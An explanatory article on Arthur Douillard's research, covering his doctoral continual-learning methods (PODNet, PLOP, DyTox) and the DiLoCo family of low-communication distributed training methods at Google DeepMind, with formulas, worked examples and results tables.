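# Arthur Douillard: from continual learning to distributed training at Google DeepMind

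## Doctoral research on continual learning in Paris

Arthur Douillard is a French machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. He earned his doctorate at Sorbonne Université in Paris in 2022 for work on continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks or classes without losing what it learned earlier. He then joined DeepMind and became lead author of DiLoCo, a method for training language models on computers connected by slow links.

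### How a network learns, and how it forgets

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and puts out a probability for each class it knows. To train it, researchers run labelled examples through it and compute a loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get further from the labels. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, and the simplest one is

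new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. Most optimizers in use add some memory to this. One with momentum moves along a running average of recent gradients, and Adam, a very common choice, also scales the step separately for each weight.

Suppose a network has learned fifty classes and then trains only on photographs of a fifty-first. The gradient depends only on the examples in the loss, so nothing penalizes errors on the first fifty. Training adjusts the weights to fit the new class, and accuracy on the old ones collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Retraining on all the data would fix it, but Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *PODNet* that privacy rules and limits on storage or computing often make this impossible.

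One partial remedy is rehearsal, which mixes a few saved examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. Another is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal features of another (the teacher). Engineers first used it to compress large networks into small ones. In continual learning, the teacher is usually a frozen copy of the same model from just before the new task, and an extra term in the loss penalizes the student for diverging from it. The model can't learn the new classes if this term is too strong, and forgets the old ones if it is too weak. Much of Douillard's doctoral work concerns what the student should have to copy.

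### The thesis and the arrangement with Heuritech

Douillard wrote his thesis, *Continual Learning for Computer Vision*, in English under Matthieu Cord, who held posts at both Sorbonne Université and valeo.ai, the research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo. The page on Douillard at ISIR, the university's institute for intelligent systems and robotics, lists him in its machine-learning team, MLIA. Cord also belonged to LIP6, the university's computer science laboratory, whose *2006-2022 Publications* includes two papers from 2021 by Cord and Douillard.

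Throughout his doctorate, Douillard was also affiliated with the Paris company Heuritech. According to *About Heuritech*, a profile on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle, two people with doctorates in artificial intelligence founded the company in 2013 to forecast fashion trends, and its clients include Louis Vuitton and Moncler. Heuritech describes research as part of its identity and publishes at the main computer vision conferences. Douillard listed both affiliations on PODNet, PLOP and DyTox, his three main papers of these years, and gave a Heuritech e-mail address on PODNet and DyTox. Two of his PODNet co-authors, Charles Ollion and Thomas Robert, worked at the company. The bibliography page *Arthur Douillard* also lists a 2020 paper on measuring the colors of multicolored garments. A fashion company has an obvious use for classifiers that can learn new classes, but the three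 continual learning papers use only public research datasets.

### Copying sums instead of pixels

PODNet takes its name from "pooled outputs distillation". Douillard wrote the paper with Cord, Ollion, Robert and Eduardo Valle of the University of Campinas in Brazil. The model is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel. The numbers, called activations, record how strongly some pattern is present at each place.

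Douillard and his co-authors distill these grids by training the new model to match the old one's sum for every row and every column in each channel. Matching every individual activation turned out to be too strict, while matching only the total of each grid leaves the activations free to move anywhere within it.

Suppose the old model's activations form a two-by-two grid with 1s in the upper left and lower right corners and 0s elsewhere, and the new model has its 1s in the other two corners. Every row and column still sums to 1, so the penalty is zero, while matching activation by activation would give a penalty of 4. If both 1s moved into the top row, the row sums would change to 2 and 0, and the penalty would be positive. Matching only the grand total would give no penalty in either case.

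With $a_{c,w,h}$ for the activation in channel $c$, column $w$ and row $h$, the row half of the loss is

$$L_{\text{width}}=\sum_{c}\sum_{h}\Big\|\sum_{w}a^{\text{old}}_{c,w,h}-\sum_{w}a^{\text{new}}_{c,w,h}\Big\|^{2}$$

and $L_{\text{height}}$ is the same with $w$ and $h$ exchanged. The whole distillation term is

$$L_{\text{POD}}=\lambda_c\cdot\text{average over intermediate layers of }(L_{\text{width}}+L_{\text{height}})+\lambda_f\,\|e^{\text{old}}-e^{\text{new}}\|^{2}$$

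where $e$ is the embedding, the list of numbers that the last layer before the classifier puts out. The two constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_f$ balance the parts. A further factor, the square root of (classes seen so far ÷ classes in the current task), multiplies both, so the pull toward the old model gets stronger as there is more to lose. With a hundred classes seen and one class per task, it equals ten.

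PODNet's second new component is its classifier. Earlier methods compared a photograph's embedding with one reference vector for each class. PODNet uses ten per class, on the reasoning that some drift in the embeddings is unavoidable and does less harm when a class has several reference vectors.

The hardest test used CIFAR100, a standard set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The model first learned 50 classes together and then the other 50 one at a time, with 20 stored images for each old class. After every step the researchers measured accuracy on all classes seen so far, and they averaged the results over the run. PODNet scored 61.40%. The best earlier method, UCIR by Saihui Hou and colleagues, which distills only the final embedding, scored 49.30%. The gap was less than one percentage point when the new classes came in five batches of ten, so PODNet's large advantage is specific to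 long runs of small steps.

Douillard and colleagues also tested the method's components separately on the same test. With their classifier and no distillation, accuracy was 41.56%. Distilling the final embedding raised it to 53.29%. Adding an exact match of the intermediate activations lowered it to 49.74%, and matching only their row and column sums instead gave the 61.40%. The sums raised accuracy on the oldest classes by 7 points and lowered it on the newest by 0.2. This is clean evidence for the looser constraint, since both versions distilled the same layers.

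However, PODNet's lead depended heavily on the number of classes in the first task. When that task had 10 classes instead of 50, PODNet fell to 45.09% and UCIR to 43.25%, which removed most of the lead. A year and a half later, Douillard, Ramé and colleagues (2021) included a less favourable comparison in *DyTox*, reprinting CIFAR100 results from the paper on a rival method, with classes arriving in equal batches from the start. PODNet came last. Over 50 steps of two classes, it averaged 51.19%, compared with 56.08% for iCaRL, an older method that PODNet had beaten by 17 points in its own protocol. The network and the memory rule also differed, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, a likely explanation for PODNet's poor result is that distillation can only preserve existing features, and a network that has seen only two classes has learned few useful ones.

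### When "background" changes its meaning

*PLOP* (Douillard, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the next paper, moved from labelling whole photographs to semantic segmentation, where the model assigns a class to every pixel. It addressed a difficulty that image classifiers do not have. Yifu Chen was at Sorbonne Université, Arnaud Dapogny was at the company Datakalab, and Cord was again the last author.

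Continual learning for segmentation has a problem called background shift. Segmentation datasets have a background class for pixels that belong to nothing of interest, but in continual learning, annotators label only the classes of the current step, and everything else becomes background. Suppose a model has learned "person" and the next step introduces "train". In a new photograph of passengers on a platform, the train is labeled as a train but the passengers are labeled as background, which trains the model to classify people as background. Objects from classes introduced in later steps are also labeled as background.

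PLOP repairs the labels with the help of the old model, in four steps:

1. Run the old model on the new photograph and note the class it predicts for each pixel.
2. Where the annotators gave a pixel one of the new classes, keep their label.
3. Where they wrote "background", use the old model's prediction as a pseudo-label. The passengers become "person" again, and pixels that the old model also takes for background stay background.
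4. Drop the pixels on which the old model was unsure.

The method measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class and high when it is spread over many. Each class has its own cutoff, based on the median entropy of the pixels that the old model assigns to it. The new classes would dominate an image with few accepted pseudo-labels, so the method also reduces that image's weight in the loss.

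The "LOP" in PLOP stands for Local POD. Sums across the full width of an image blur small objects, which hardly matters for labeling the whole image but matters a lot for labeling each pixel. PLOP therefore computes PODNet's row and column sums over the whole feature grid and again within smaller regions, at a half and a quarter of the scale. It does not store any old images.

On the Pascal VOC 2012 dataset, PLOP learned 15 classes first and then five more one at a time. It reached a mean intersection over union of 54.64%, compared with 29.29% for the best earlier method, MiB by Fabio Cermelli and colleagues. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels given that class in both the prediction and the truth, divided by the number given it in either; the mean is taken over classes. MiB had already tackled background shift by letting a background pixel count as any of the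 old classes, without assigning it to a specific one.

A model trained on all 20 classes together reached 77.40%, more than 20 points above PLOP. Most of the shortfall came from the classes learned later. PLOP scored 65.12% on the first 15 classes and the background, but only 21.11% on the last five. When those five were added in one step, PLOP and MiB both scored about 70% overall. When the model learned ten classes first and then ten more one at a time, PLOP dropped to 30.45% and MiB to 12.65%.

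Both halves of the method were necessary. On a validation set, ordinary training on the new labels scored 3.99%. Adding pseudo-labels raised that to 19.74%, and adding Local POD as well raised it to 50.41%. Douillard and colleagues also tested a version that used the true labels to remove every wrong pseudo-label. It scored 54.09%, against 52.31% for the full method, so errors in the pseudo-labels lowered the score only slightly. PLOP has no way to recognize future classes in the background, a problem that Douillard and colleagues left for later work.

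None of this work needed much hardware. Each model trained on two graphics cards, and training took less than two hours for the main Pascal VOC test.

### One token per task

PODNet and PLOP keep the same network layers and limit how their weights may change. Other researchers let the network grow. The strongest such method at the time, DER, adds a complete new feature extractor for every task. This protects the old extractors, but without pruning the network reaches 561 million weights after 50 tasks on CIFAR100. DyTox was an attempt to get the benefit of growth while adding very few weights. It was also the first paper Douillard wrote with Alexandre Ramé, then at Sorbonne Université. Their co-authors were Guillaume Couairon, of Sorbonne Université and Meta AI, and Cord.

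DyTox is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector of 384 numbers. Five blocks of self-attention then let every patch vector take in information from all the others. All tasks share these blocks, and they run once per image. What comes next is specific to a task, although the weights are still shared. One last block combines the patch vectors into a single summary, and what goes into the summary depends on a *task token*, a learned vector of 384 numbers. In symbols,

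$$e_i=\text{TAB}([\theta_i,\,x])$$

where $x$ stands for the processed patches, $\theta_i$ for the token of task $i$, and TAB for the shared "task-attention block". Inside the block, the token acts as a query: each patch gets a score for how well it matches the token, and patches with high scores count for more in the summary $e_i$.

When a new task arrives, DyTox adds a new token and a small classifier for the new classes. It freezes the old tokens and classifiers during the main part of training. At test time, the last block runs once with each token, each classifier gives probabilities for its own classes, and the model concatenates them. Unlike several earlier growing networks, DyTox doesn't need to be given the task a photograph came from. The shared blocks can still drift, so DyTox also uses rehearsal and plain distillation on the output probabilities.

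A token adds about 0.004% to a model of some 11 million weights, and each further task makes a pass through the network 2.24% slower. On CIFAR100 with 50 tasks, sharing the last block across tasks gave a final accuracy of 52.34% with 10.77 million weights, while using a separate copy for each task gave 56.00% with 97.59 million.

The original paper reported the best results yet on ImageNet1000, a set of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, but those figures had to be corrected. Douillard and colleagues explained in an erratum that their program, when it ran on several graphics processors, had let each processor choose its own rehearsal images. On two processors the choices overlapped by only 1% to 10%. The model had therefore rehearsed on up to several times as many old images as the rules allowed and its competitors had used. The table below gives the accuracies, in percent,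 with the correct memory size. The first figure in each cell is the average over all steps, and the second is the accuracy after the last step.

| Test | DyTox as published | DyTox corrected | DER, unpruned | WA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, 10 steps | 73.66 / 60.67 | 67.33 / 51.68 | 75.36 / 65.22 | 69.46 / 53.78 |
| CIFAR100, 50 steps | 70.20 / 52.34 | 64.39 / 43.47 | 72.41 / 59.08 | 64.32 / 42.14 |
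| ImageNet100, 10 steps | 77.15 / 69.10 | 71.85 / 57.94 | 77.18 / 66.70 | – |
| ImageNet1000, 10 steps | 71.29 / 63.34 | 68.14 / 59.75 | 68.84 / 60.16 | 65.67 / 55.60 |

WA is a fixed-size network that rescales its classifier after learning new classes. On CIFAR100, the corrected DyTox is about as accurate as WA over 50 steps and less accurate over 10. On ImageNet1000, its accuracy is within a point of DER's, with 11.36 million weights to DER's 116.89 million. The claim about size still holds after the correction, because the rehearsal memory doesn't affect the number of weights, but the basic model no longer has the highest accuracy. The test of separate last blocks above also used the oversized memory, so both of its accuracies are probably too high.

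A variant called DyTox+ still averaged 73.21% on ImageNet1000 after the correction, the highest in the comparison. It uses MixUp, which trains the model on blends of two images and their labels. The competing methods did not use MixUp, so it is hard to know how much of the lead comes from the tokens. According to the erratum, the accidental use of separate memories does make sense where each machine holds its own data, as in federated learning.

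Methods of this family were still in use in 2025, when Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot taught a tutorial on them, *Apprentissage continu appliqué à la classification d'images*. Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists newer work that uses a teacher model and a student model to reduce forgetting in models that handle both images and text. Forgetting remains unsolved, and another abstract in the same listing, which runs into 2026, describes large pretrained models as still fundamentally limited in accumulating experience.

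Douillard presented DyTox at the CVPR conference in New Orleans in June 2022. That year he also co-authored, with Oleksiy Ostapenko, Timothée Lesort and others, a study of continual learning that starts from large pretrained models. ServiceNow lists the study among its research (*Arthur Douillard*). Douillard completed his doctorate in 2022, before his work at DeepMind turned him toward training models across distant computers.

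## The move to DeepMind and the first DiLoCo papers

Douillard had probably joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by the end of 2022. *NEVIS'22* (Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues, 2022), a paper first posted that November, lists him as a co-author with a DeepMind address. No known public statement gives his start date, his first job title or his reasons for changing subject.

At DeepMind, Douillard first continued to work on continual learning. He contributed to NEVIS'22, a benchmark made of 106 image classification datasets from thirty years of computer vision papers. A model learns the datasets in chronological order and is scored on both its errors and the computation it uses. Douillard worked on the data-loading libraries, a PyTorch version of the code, and the public release. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who led DeepMind's continual learning team, helped conceive the benchmark and coordinated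 the work. In April 2023 Douillard co-authored a paper that used the benchmark, *Towards Compute-Optimal Transfer Learning* (Caccia, Galashov et al., 2023). He and his colleagues removed the smallest filters from a pretrained image network before training it on new tasks, which improved performance by more than 20% when the computing budget was small.

DiLoCo followed seven months later. Five of its nine authors had worked on NEVIS'22: Douillard, Ranzato, Qixuan Feng, Andrei Rusu and Jiajun Shen. The change of subject therefore seems to have been more a group's move than one person's. There may also be a link to Paris. DiLoCo depends on averaging the weights of separately trained models, and it cites work on such averaging by Ramé, Couairon and Cord, Douillard's co-authors on DyTox.

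### Why standard training needs one site

In data-parallel training, every worker (a chip or group of chips) holds a full copy of the model. At each step, each worker computes a gradient on its share of the batch, the set of examples for that step. The workers then average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. The result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

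Exchanging gradients at every step requires fast links between workers. Suppose a model has 400 million weights, each value in the gradient takes four bytes, and the workers take two steps a second. Each worker then has to send 1.6 gigabytes at every step, which requires about 26 gigabits per second (Gbps), and receive the average as well. Links that fast are available inside a data center but are scarce and expensive between distant sites. On a slower link, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. One failed chip can also stop the whole run, because no worker can continue until all have exchanged gradients. As late as April 2026, Douillard (2026) wrote in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on DeepMind's website, that training a frontier model traditionally depends on identical chips in near-perfect synchronization.

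### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that workers train alone for long stretches and merge their results only now and then. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Rachita Chhaparia, Yani Donchev, Adhiguna Kuncoro and Arthur Szlam joined the five NEVIS'22 veterans on the paper, which has no breakdown of who did what. The algorithm repeats four steps:

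1. Copy the shared weights to every worker. Each worker has its own part of the training data.
2. Let each worker take about 500 inner steps on its own data, with no communication. The inner optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.
3. For each worker, subtract its new weights from the weights it started with. Send these differences to a central server and average them. The average is the outer gradient.
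4. Pass the outer gradient to a second optimizer, Nesterov momentum, which updates the shared weights. This is one outer step.

With $k$ workers, shared weights $\theta^{(t-1)}$ at the start of round $t$, and weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$ on worker $i$ at the end of it, the outer gradient is

$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}-\theta_i^{(t)}\right)$$

The old weights come first in the subtraction because an optimizer subtracts gradients, so subtracting $\Delta$ moves the shared weights toward the workers' updated weights.

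Take a model with a single weight, 1.00, and two workers that end their inner steps at 0.90 and 0.80. The differences are 0.10 and 0.20, so the outer gradient is 0.15. Plain averaging would set the shared weight to 1.00 − 0.15 = 0.85. Nesterov momentum keeps a running total $v$ of past outer gradients, which starts at zero. In its usual form, with the DiLoCo settings of 0.9 for momentum and 0.7 for the outer learning rate, the update is

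$$v_{\text{new}}=0.9\,v_{\text{old}}+\Delta,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-0.7\,(\Delta+0.9\,v_{\text{new}})$$

In the first round $v_{\text{new}}$ is 0.15, the bracket is 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285, and the weight moves by 0.7 × 0.285 = 0.1995, to 0.8005. This is well past the average and almost exactly where the second worker ended. Because the memory carries over, the shared weight would move by another 0.085 in the same direction in the second round even if both workers finished that round where they started it, making the outer gradient zero.

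Much of this comes from federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 to train models on mobile phones without collecting the users' data. In federated averaging, each device also trains locally and a server averages the results. DiLoCo becomes federated averaging if its outer optimizer simply subtracts the outer gradient. Later researchers had added stronger outer optimizers, and one group had already used Nesterov momentum, on a one-layer language model with two workers that synchronized every 20 steps. DiLoCo's contribution was to combine AdamW as the inner optimizer, Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer and hundreds of inner steps, and to show that this works on transformers with up to 64 workers. This was not obvious in advance, because a 2021 study of image classifiers had found that local training got worse with 16 or more workers, even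 when they synchronized every eight steps.

Nesterov momentum worked better as the outer optimizer than plain averaging or Adam, and Adam was also unstable. Each worker keeps its own AdamW averages between rounds. Synchronizing them as well tripled the traffic without a significant gain.

### Results on web text

The researchers trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million weights on C4, a large collection of web text. They measured perplexity on text held out from training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Each worker was a machine with 16 A100 graphics processors, and the machines were not all in the same region.

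In the main experiment, a model with 150 million weights was first trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then trained it with DiLoCo for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, or 64,000 steps per worker. The table compares this with other ways of using the computation.

| Method | Exchanges between workers | Training time | Computation and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 0 | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
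| Batch 8 times larger, data-parallel | 64,000 | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Batch 8 times larger, one worker | 0 | 8× | 8× | 15.30 |
| 8 times as many steps, one worker | 0 | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 128 | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because it uses the same time and computation as DiLoCo. DiLoCo reached a lower perplexity with 500 times fewer exchanges. However, the researchers tuned the outer optimizer and left the inner settings unchanged. A larger batch often works best with a different learning rate, so the large-batch baseline might have done better with its own tuning.

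The only baseline that beat DiLoCo was a single worker that trained for eight times as many steps. It used the same amount of data and computation as DiLoCo but took eight times as long. Returns diminished quickly as workers were added. Going from 8 workers to 64 multiplied the computation by eight but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

For these runs, the researchers sorted the documents into clusters by content and gave each worker a different cluster. Eight workers scored 15.08 with documents assigned at random, so the uneven split did no harm, although it should have made the task harder. The workers' outer gradients also agreed more in direction when the inner phases were longer, even though one might expect the workers to drift apart. Douillard and colleagues suggest that the random noise of individual steps cancels out over a long phase and leaves a common direction.

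DiLoCo's performance suffered little when workers failed to communicate or left during training. In one test, each worker had a 50% chance of failing to send its outer gradient in any round, in which case it continued from its own weights. Final perplexity was 2.1% higher than with perfect communication. In another test, starting with four workers and ending with eight gave about the same result as starting with eight and ending with four, so the result depended mainly on the total amount of computation rather than its timing.

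The interval of 500 steps was a compromise. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps made perplexity only 2.9% worse than synchronizing every 50. Each exchange still sends a value for every weight at once, which can saturate a slow link. Dropping half the values raised perplexity by just 0.39%, and later DiLoCo papers cut the bandwidth much further.

The largest model in these tests had 400 million weights, about a thousandth the size of the leading models of the time. The improvement over one worker grew from 4.33% at 60 million weights to 7.45% at 150 million, then barely changed, reaching 7.49% at 400 million. The researchers expected the method to do even better at larger scales but had not tested this. The algorithm also required every worker to finish its 500 steps before the merge, so one slow machine would hold up the others.

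### DiPaCo and its 256 paths

DiLoCo removes the need to put all the chips in one place, but every worker must still hold the whole model. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng et al., 2024) removes that requirement too. DiPaCo, short for Distributed Path Composition, divides a transformer into levels, each with several interchangeable modules. A path combines one module from each level into a complete language model. With two levels of 16 modules each, there are 16 × 16 = 256 paths. Each path has 150 million weights, and no machine has to hold more than one path.

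Each document normally goes to a single path, chosen based on its first 32 tokens. The sorting happens before the main training, so each worker can receive its documents in advance. First, a clustering algorithm groups the documents by content, and the paths train on these groups. The researchers then run all the paths on a small reserved set of documents to find which path predicts each one best. They train a simple classifier to identify that path from the document's first tokens, then use it to sort all the documents again.

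The workers use DiLoCo to synchronize the shared modules, but average each module separately. In a 16 × 16 model, 16 paths pass through each module, and only the workers on those paths contribute to its outer gradient.

The researchers compared DiPaCo with an ordinary, or dense, model of 1.3 billion weights, which reached a perplexity of 11.41. DiPaCo reached 12.39 with one path per document. Keeping each path's best weights, as measured on a small validation set, improved this to 12.22. Letting the model choose a new path every 64 tokens at test time brought it to 11.38, and every 16 tokens to 11.26. DiPaCo therefore beat the dense model only when it switched paths frequently. These tests scored existing text. When generating text, the model would have to recompute its stored intermediate results for everything written so far at each switch, and the researchers had not tried to reduce this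 extra computation.

Training DiPaCo took 45% less time than training the dense model but used far more hardware. Each path needed an eighth as many devices as the dense model, so running all 256 paths at once would take 32 times as many. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that DiPaCo is much less efficient per unit of computation. They designed it for a possible future in which computation is cheap and communication is expensive, assumptions they call unrealistic for training at the time.

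Smaller runs help show where the gain came from. With 64 workers and equal training time, one shared model under DiLoCo scored 14.96, an 8 × 8 DiPaCo 13.37, and 64 fully separate models 12.76. Most of the improvement came from having more weights in total, and sharing modules hurt performance at this size. Sharing became useful at 256 paths, where separate models overfitted by learning their own small portions of the data too closely. A DiPaCo of that size avoided this, with every document assigned to two paths during training.

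DiPaCo also compared DiLoCo directly with synchronization at every step. DiLoCo's perplexity was 0.3 points better on a 2 × 2 model and 0.6 points better on a 4 × 4 model, but 0.1 points worse on an 8 × 8 model. The researchers were surprised that the penalty was so small, though the 8 × 8 result leaves open whether it grows with more paths.

The DiPaCo author note credits Douillard, Feng and Rusu with "equal core contributions" and, apparently, Ranzato, Shen and Szlam with "equal leading contributions". The other authors are Kuncoro, Donchev, Chhaparia and a newcomer, Ionel Gog. Ranzato and Szlam had worked on a related idea with Sam Gross in 2017, sorting images among separate expert networks. Douillard's own precedent was DyTox, which gave each task a small dedicated part of a shared network. Douillard and colleagues write that they designed DiPaCo "with continual learning in mind" and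 hoped to apply it there eventually. That is the clearest link between continual learning and distributed training in these early papers, although it does not explain why Douillard moved from one to the other.

### Tests outside DeepMind

In 2024 Sami Jaghouar, Jack Min Ong and Johannes Hagemann of the company Prime Intellect released OpenDiLoCo, an open-source implementation of DiLoCo. Later that year the company used the method to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over several continents. The model was 25 times the size of the largest one in the original DiLoCo paper, and its training showed that the method could work over the public internet.

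A model can predict text well and still be a poor basis for a chatbot. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) note that earlier work had mostly compared loss and perplexity, and they also followed a model through the later stages of training. They used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source program for every stage of building a chatbot, to train a model with 550 million weights on eight processors. One version used standard data-parallel training throughout. A second used DiLoCo throughout, synchronizing every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps afterwards. The third used DiLoCo for pretraining and the standard method afterwards.

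After pretraining, DiLoCo scored 0.179 on CORE, a combined measure of basic language abilities, compared with 0.207 for standard training. The gap was much wider after the last stage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Standard | DiLoCo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 33.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
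| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

The first two tests are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so a score near 25% is no better than guessing. The hybrid did no better than the full DiLoCo version, which suggests that the damage occurred during pretraining. Acker and colleagues call the damage irreversible. They propose that the workers' internal representations drift apart during the long inner phases, and that averaging them gives a model that predicts text adequately but cannot adapt to dialogue.

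That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study covered one small model, reported no repeat runs, and did not measure the drift directly. The DiLoCo version was also clearly worse before the later stages began. Its pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher, which corresponds to 16% to 22% higher perplexity. In the original experiments, by contrast, DiLoCo had matched or beaten data-parallel training. One possible reason is that the nanochat experiment divided a batch of 524,288 tokens among eight workers, while in the original each worker had a batch of that size. Douillard and colleagues had warned in 2023 that workers become unstable when their batches are too small. The weak start could explain much of the model's later performance, without any special damage from DiLoCo. Acker and colleagues accept that the gap in loss shrinks in larger models but expect it to remain noticeable,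 though they had not yet tested this.

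## From Streaming DiLoCo to Decoupled DiLoCo

The first version of DiLoCo still sent the whole model at every exchange, and one slow worker could hold up all the others. A model with a billion weights at four bytes each is 4 gigabytes, which takes 32 seconds to send over a 1 Gbps link, and the workers sat idle during the transfer.

### Sending the model in fragments

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, January 2025) changed how workers exchange data in three ways: they send the model in fragments, continue training while the data travels, and compress what they send.

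A wider Google team worked on the paper. Keith Rush, Zachary Charles, Zachary Garrett and Satyen Kale came from Google Research. Rush, Charles and Garrett had co-written a 2021 federated learning paper with Brendan McMahan and others, which set out the general scheme of inner and outer optimizers that DiLoCo follows. Alexandre Ramé, Douillard's co-author on DyTox, was also an author. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several others for feedback and "leadership support".

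Each fragment consists of three transformer layers, and workers synchronize one fragment at a time. With two fragments and 100 inner steps between exchanges, for example, they synchronize one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, but each exchange carries only half the model. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so the peak load on the link falls by a factor of eight, while the total amount of data stays the same.

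FedPart, a similar method from the same period, freezes every layer that is not about to be exchanged. When Douillard and his co-authors tried this, the loss rose by 20% because 15 of the model's 18 layers were frozen at any given time.

Fragments also save memory. DiLoCo has to store the last shared weights and the outer momentum, so it needs two thirds more memory than data-parallel training. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in ordinary computer memory and load only the fragment due to be synchronized. For a model with 100 billion weights, this is estimated to increase memory use on the accelerator chips by only about 2%.

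To keep training during an exchange, a worker sends its outer gradient for a fragment and moves on to the next inner steps. When the average arrives, the worker applies the outer optimizer to the old shared fragment and blends the result with its own current version:

new fragment = α × own version + (1 − α) × merged version

An α of 1 would make the worker ignore the others, and an α of 0 would make it discard what it had learned in that fragment while the data was traveling. The main experiments allowed one step for the exchange. In tests on a model with 500 million weights, allowing ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend no more than five, since longer delays save little further time.

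Compression cuts each value in the outer gradient to four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, so a worker sends only the direction and rough size of each change. The receiving side adds the values at full precision, and the researchers found no loss of quality. Setting some values to zero, as in the first DiLoCo experiments, gave clearly worse results.

The largest model had four billion weights. The most demanding comparison of all three changes together used a model with one billion weights and up to 250 billion tokens, about ten times the usual amount for a model of that size. Data-parallel training would have sent 4,418 terabytes between the two workers, and Streaming DiLoCo sent 11, which is 400 times less. Synchronizing every 100 steps reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and compression reduced it by another factor of four. Both methods ended with a loss of 2.45.

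Two workers is the easiest case for any method that merges models, so the results don't yet establish the "distributed free lunch" in the paper's subtitle. Douillard and colleagues named scaling to more workers as the most needed next step.

### Eager updates

One or two training steps may be too short a time to send a fragment over a very slow link. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) allows a whole inner phase for the transfer.

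The simple way to do this is to apply each averaged outer gradient one phase late. On a model with 500 million weights, that raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01. The remedy relies on the fact that each worker already has one up-to-date piece of the average, its own outer gradient. It combines this with the older outer gradients from everyone else. For worker $m$ out of $M$, with $H$ inner steps in a phase, the combination is

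$$\tilde{\Delta}_m^{(t)}=\frac{1}{M}\Big(\Delta_m^{(t)}+\sum_{m'\neq m}\Delta_{m'}^{(t-H)}\Big)$$

If two workers' outer gradients for a single weight were 0.10 and 0.20 in the last phase and are 0.06 and 0.12 in this one, the first worker uses (0.06 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.13 and the second uses (0.12 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.11. They no longer apply the same update, so their copies of the model can drift apart over time. *LACCO* (November 2026) identifies this as a weakness of eager updates and offers an alternative that keeps the copies consistent.

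The estimated bandwidth savings are largest for big models, because as models grow, computation increases faster than the amount of data to send. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion weights, where each training step takes 4.9 seconds, data-parallel training needs 471.5 Gbps to keep the chips busy. Streaming DiLoCo needs 1.4 Gbps, and eager updates reduce that to 0.4 Gbps.

The models that Kale and colleagues actually trained had at most one billion weights, and the training used two workers. The table gives the results after 250 billion tokens, with training times estimated for a 1 Gbps link. HellaSwag is a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

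| Method | Terabytes exchanged | Hours at 1 Gbps | Loss | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 4,418 | 1,097 | 2.45 | 53.86% |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 11.05 | 8.75 | 2.45 | 54.24% |
| Streaming DiLoCo with eager updates | 11.05 | 6.75 | 2.46 | 53.30% |

Eager updates reduced quality slightly, and most in the shortest run (2.69 against 2.66 after 25 billion tokens). They make sense only where the link is too slow for ordinary Streaming DiLoCo.

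### Larger models and more workers

The first DiLoCo paper tuned the outer optimizer but not the data-parallel baseline. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods more fairly by searching for the best learning rate and batch size for each separately, at seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights. The DiLoCo workers synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data-parallel training.

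| Model size | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two workers it turns into a small gain. The researchers fitted curves to these results and used them to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion weights, without further tuning. DiLoCo beat data-parallel training at both sizes, as the curves had predicted.

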